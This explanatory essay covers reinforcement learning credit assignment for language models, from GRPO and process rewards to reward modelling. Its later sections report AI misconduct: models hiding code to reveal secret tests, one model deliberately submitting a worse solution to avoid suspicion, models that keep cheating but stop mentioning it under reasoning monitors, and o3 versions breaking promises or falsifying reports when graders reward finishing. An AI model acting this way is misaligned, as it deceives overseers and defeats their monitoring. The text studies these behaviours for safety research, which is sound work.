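Learned values can be wrong, and a mind that can make long plans can also reason its way to bad ones. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern argues that complex systems often deal with this by learning at two levels. An inner process learns quickly from frequent signals that may be misleading, and an outer process corrects it using a slow signal that is hard to cheat. DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents this way to play a capture-the-flag video game. Within a match, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, a selection process used the match results to replace weak agents with copies of strong ones, altering the copies and their internal rewards.

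Gwern thinks pain does something similar for a single animal. A person plans using learned estimates of what will turn out well, and pain keeps these estimates tied to the actual condition of skin, muscles and joints. It has to hurt, because a painless signal of damage would be easy to ignore. If running across burning sand towards water felt good whenever the person thought the plan was sensible, nothing would stop them when the plan was mistaken.

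People who feel no pain injure themselves repeatedly and often die young, but they lack both the information that pain carries and its unpleasantness, so it is unclear which absence causes the harm. Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy, tried to supply the information alone. His team made gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and gave a warning to patients with dead nerves. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, feel pain but do not mind it, and they also harm themselves. In both cases people had the information and still came to harm, which suggests that the unpleasantness matters.

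The patients' off switch also shows why pain has to be outside a person's control. The mind cannot alter the pain that corrects it, just as Eurisko's rules could not alter the code that Lenat finally put beyond their reach. People can decide to bear pain for a good enough reason, such as a vaccination, but they cannot decide to stop feeling it.

A burn hurts at once, but correcting a bad habit or plan through pain takes many painful experiences. Pain evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and it is an imperfect guide to bodily harm. Many serious diseases cause no pain until it is too late, while chronic pain can continue for years after an injury has healed. People cannot switch pain off, even when it is a false alarm.

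## Language model agents: scoring the steps between question and answer

An animal feels pain while it can still change what it is doing, but a language model working on a long problem usually gets no such signal. It may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or it may act as an *agent* and spend hours opening files, running commands and searching the web. At the end, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the finished code. This produces a single score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show which steps helped.

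Here, the state is all the text available to the model at one moment: the question, what it has written so far and whatever its tools have returned. A checker can evaluate only the final state.

### One score for every step

The most common method makes no attempt to evaluate the others. According to *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction for programmers, the usual training algorithm as of June 2026 was GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt i receives a reward r(i), typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

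A(i) = (r(i) − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A(i) is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes every word of the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for £2 and takes 25% off. The model must calculate the price of 12 pens, and makes four attempts. One attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

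| Attempt | Steps | Reward | Score for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 pens are 4 packs; 4 packs cost £8; a quarter off leaves £6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 12 pens are 4 packs; 4 packs cost £8; 25p off leaves £7.75 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 12 pens are 4 packs; 4 packs cost £8; a quarter of that is £2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24; a quarter off leaves £18 | 0 | −0.58 |

Attempts 2 and 3 start with the same two correct steps as attempt 1, so training on them discourages those steps along with the mistakes that follow. But the successful attempt also contains the steps, and their scores over the whole group add up to about +0.6. The mistake in attempt 4 gets only that attempt's −0.58. The same crude averaging worked for the five-square game, and it has the same weakness here. Two attempts at a long task soon diverge, and a step that occurs in only one of them takes that attempt's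 score.

The group's average reward is an estimate of the model's chance of answering the question, so GRPO has a value estimate for the starting state only. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the estimate doesn't help. If a model solves a question once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success 85% of the time.

The method is crude, but it works well on questions the model can sometimes answer. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes R1-Zero, a version rewarded only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It is hard to tell whether the model learned new ways to reason or just used old ones more often, because nobody knows everything that was in its earlier training. Abdulsalam,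 Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this question in an artificial setting, where a model first learned chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. They knew all of its earlier training and could check every rewrite. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model went on to solve problems they had held out of training.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer also reinforces right answers reached by bad reasoning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school maths problems. Models trained on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on steps, and needed far less labelling. But getting the reasoning right too required feedback on steps, or a learned reward that imitated it. Their best system cut the share of correct answers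 with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

### What a step is worth

The traditional way to value the states in between is to train a value network, like AlphaZero's value output. The network reads an unfinished answer and predicts the final reward, and the change in its prediction from one word to the next shows whether the answer is getting better. Earlier training of language models generally used one. DeepSeek dropped it partly to save memory, because the value network is often as large as the model itself. The network may also have contributed little. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2024) that such networks barely beat guessing at picking the best of several possible next steps.

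People can also label the steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had workers mark each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A *process reward model* then learned to predict the resulting 800,000 labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct, so a ten-step solution with 0.95 for every step scores about 0.60.

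Labels of this kind are expensive, and the workers have to understand the mathematics. The model itself is a cheaper source. The program stops a solution partway, has the model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 completions started before a step succeed, and 2 of 8 started after it do, the step lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25.

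| Point in the solution | Continuations that succeed | Value | Score for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | |
| After step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| After step 3 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| Final answer, which is right | | 1 | +0.375 |

An outcome score would have praised step 2 with the rest, although the solution succeeded in spite of it.

With only eight continuations, the estimates are rough. The drop of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22, so it is probably real, but a drop of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting a drop that small takes a couple of hundred continuations on each side of a step. Even eight per step means 160 extra attempts for a 20-step solution.

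The counts are also an unreliable measure of correctness, because a model may notice an error and recover, or reach the right number by luck, which makes the wrong step look harmless. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba reported in 2025 that process reward models trained on such counts did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a model acting as judge. The value of a step also depends, as in chess, on who continues from it. Amrith Setlur and colleagues used this in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) by having a different model write the continuations. If that model is too strong, it succeeds from everywhere and every step scores zero, just as all five squares are worth 1 to a player who always steps right. If it is too weak, it fails from everywhere and every step again scores zero, so the scores are most useful when the model's strength is in between.

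How the scores enter the reward matters as much as where they come from. The scores in the table are changes in value, so they add up to +0.25, the final result of 1 minus the starting value of 0.75. Under this method, called potential-based shaping, an extra step that makes no progress earns nothing. Adding up the values themselves would reward the model for every step it wrote. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues found this problem in 2024, when a model trained on step rewards learned to collect them by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps.

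### Step scores against outcome scores

In Lightman and colleagues' main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each method chose one to submit. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which confounds the comparison, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where the solutions were the same.

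Using scores to choose among finished solutions is easier than training a model on them, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scores. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which introduced labels from trial continuations, tested the scores in both uses.

| Training of a seven-billion-parameter model | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
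| Rewards for outcomes | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewards for steps | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards were better on both sets, but outcome rewards alone achieved about three-fifths of the gain. Setlur and colleagues found a larger difference. Their step rewards needed only a fifth or a sixth as many attempts as outcome rewards to reach a given accuracy, and final accuracy was more than six percentage points higher.

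DeepSeek nevertheless gave up on step scoring for R1, and its report lists three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels were not good enough and people could not label enough steps for large-scale training. And when the scores come from a reward model, the model being trained finds ways to exploit them, so the reward model needs retraining too. DeepSeek granted that a process reward model is useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation.

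DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's method of search guided by a value network. A chess position has about 30 possible moves, while a text can continue in vastly more ways, and the company could not train a good enough value network.

The report gives no figures for these failures, so they are better evidence of the resources and effort that step scores require than of what step scores could achieve. R1's success does show that step scores were unnecessary in a field where a program can check the answers and the model already gets some right.

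### When the task takes hours

Neither condition is safe in long agent tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 8% of the time, and 200 steps about once in 28,000 attempts. Agents can recover from some errors, so their actual chance of success is higher, but it still falls as tasks get longer.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, whose designers gave it points for many events they thought led to victory. When they based the reward only on whether it won or lost, it learned about ten times more slowly and its progress partly stalled. But intermediate rewards caused a problem in Sony's racing program, which was rewarded for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance until its designers added a reward for overtaking.

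A program can use final results to score individual steps by finding states that several attempts have in common. An agent shopping online, for example, will return to the same search page in many attempts, and the program can compare what happened after each choice made there. Lang Feng and colleagues did this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). Compared with plain GRPO, the method raised success by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than 9 on a shopping test. It needs no second model or extra attempts, but it depends on states that recur exactly, and two agents writing a long program will hardly ever have identical files.

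Research agents pose a different problem because no program can check their reports for the right answer. *SciLENS* (2026) describes one that learned from a combined reward based on written criteria. Over 1,200 training steps, the reward climbed steeply and levelled off near 80. The number of tool calls per task started at about 48, dipped, rose as the agent explored more, and later fell as it became more efficient. The rising reward shows that the agent got better at satisfying the criteria, which is an improvement only to the extent that the criteria are good.

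*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) attributes slow learning to rewards that are sparse in space rather than in time. If this also holds for language models, long tasks are hard mainly because few courses of action succeed, and less because the reward comes late.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No program can check which poem is better, but a person can say which one they prefer. A *reward model* turns many such choices into a number for any answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula, which says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

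P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each pair. If the model gives 0.5 to the poem a reader chose and 1.5 to the other, it gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so training raises the first number and lowers the second.

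Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so the comparisons can show which of two answers is better but not whether both are excellent or both useless. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards agrees with all three choices. Lambert adds that workers' preferences shift as they label examples and depend on how the screen displays the choices, and that a single number at best compresses several qualities.

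A newer approach returns to written criteria, in the form of a *rubric* that lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and gives each item a weight. A second language model judges which items the answer satisfies. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't name the likely cause scores 7 out of 10. Shannon's chess formula was also a weighted sum, but his program could count pawns exactly, while a rubric score depends on how the judge reads the text. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues found that training on rubrics gave better medical answers than training on a judge's single overall rating.

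### High scores for bad work

Every one of these rewards is an estimate, and training searches for answers that score well, including those the estimate overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They let one large reward model play the part of the human, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and trained a language model on the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, roughly following

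R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Training past the peak makes the answers worse while the reward says they are improving. Larger reward models and more comparisons pushed the peak further out, but did not remove it.

The same thing happens outside such experiments. In early work on learning from human comparisons, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people comparing its attempts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had weakened the signal that held flattery in check.

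Language models used as judges have cruder weaknesses. Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that several of them would often accept an answer that contained only a colon, or only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and no solution. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also pass its hidden traits to the model trained on them.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the outside standard. A small model answered questions, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and no two runs ended alike. One model wrote about bliss, another wrote as a party loyalist, and a third had learned to output "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls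 it a toy project, but it illustrates why learned evaluations that rely on one another also need an outside standard.

Tests that run a program's code are harder to game, but a capable agent can still attack them. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that test set-up. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Unlike Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic, which arose through blind variation, these models wrote out their reasons.

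### A penalty on the written reasoning

Models often put such plans into words, but penalising the words may lead them to take shortcuts without saying so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

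This is a failure of credit assignment. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and if it only stops mentioning the shortcut, it still gets the reward the shortcut brings. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that cheated on coding tasks and trained it with a reward that included a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Google gives its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes while reasoning. Without that penalty, developers can at least read about any shortcuts the model mentions.

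### What the reward leaves behind

None of this shows what a trained model values. It could value the reward itself or finishing tasks, with reward as a by-product. Models of either kind would behave alike in ordinary training, but differently once getting the reward and finishing the task required different actions.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent will generally not be a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His argument starts from the premise that reward strengthens whatever led to it when training adjusts behaviour directly, as GRPO does. In the pens example, training makes "12 pens are 4 packs" more likely, but the model never receives the 1.73 as input.

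Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens that processing. Suppose the robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to avoid that, since it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

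Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim for high reward, because training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red things and obtaining reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for fitness, and they ended up wanting food, company and warmth. Theorems that certain learners must end up maximising reward assume that the agent tries everything, but a sensible agent avoids some things, such as addictive drugs, without trying them.

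Turner still expected agents to care about reward to some lesser degree, as people do. He allowed that training on a very broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-focused thinking, because it would be useful in all of them. He did not analyse what happens when training starts from a language model, which has turned out to be important. A robot has no reason to think about its trainer's button at first, but a language model has read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If a thought about the grader comes up during an attempt and helps the attempt succeed, training strengthens that thought too.

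### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at four stages of one training run. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward and so is not reward-seeking. A model that could fake its test results, and holds back only because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking without hacking.

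Asking the model, or telling it in the prompt what the grader likes, would prove little, since capable models often recognise a test. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed the model's beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy of the model read that the grader favours a certain coding style, say list comprehensions over loops, while users favour the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

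gap = rate when the grader favours it and users don't − rate when users favour it and the grader doesn't.

The documents need to set the grader's wishes against someone else's. In preliminary tests they described only one party, and models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader.

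For each stage of o3, the team trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and an invented EU law stayed fairly flat, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

After coding style, which is harmless, the team tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The figures are the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

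| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed that graders reward finishing, so that belief did not make it dishonest. Believing that graders reward honesty made it keep its word. A model that cared only about finishing the job would have broken the promise in both conditions, and one that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Turner's argument would lead one to expect a simple attachment to completed tasks, but this result is hard to explain that way. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

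Turner may still be right about the mechanism. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their test can't distinguish a goal from a habit of doing what graders like. Training could have produced that habit in the way he describes. But his forecast about which habits would prevail looks weaker, at least for this model.

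Models trained to hack their rewards also moved in the expected direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two such models. On one of the coding styles, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. The summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* notes that this matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack.

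The trend across training comes from a single run of one model, and it was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a project for a short course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the two results can both be right. They do show that training on checked answers does not always turn a model into a reward-seeker.

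### Why variety might favour the grader

The variety of training tasks may explain the difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, they all strengthen the habits that work there. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each specialised habit gets about 100 updates, while a general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants" can benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that enough variety lets reward-seeking thoughts dominate by the end of training, however rare they are at the start. The variety required, plotted against the initial frequency of these thoughts, is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

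Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a general framework for studying the question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026). Their *trait selection decomposition* splits the change in a trait's frequency during training into the separate pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

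Turner anticipated the argument, and his answer still has some force. Variety helps every general strategy, and "do what the user is asking for" is as general as "do what the grader rewards". Which strategy gains more should depend on how often the two disagree during training and which one is rewarded when they do. A grader with many loopholes rewards a model that studies graders. With a perfect grader, both strategies would get the same reward, so the model's starting tendencies would determine which one it follows.

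Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. A model might, for example, aim at whatever gets it kept and deployed, which is closer to fitness than to reward. During training, it would earn high scores as reliably as a reward-seeker does. It would behave differently only when a low score gave it a better chance of being kept.
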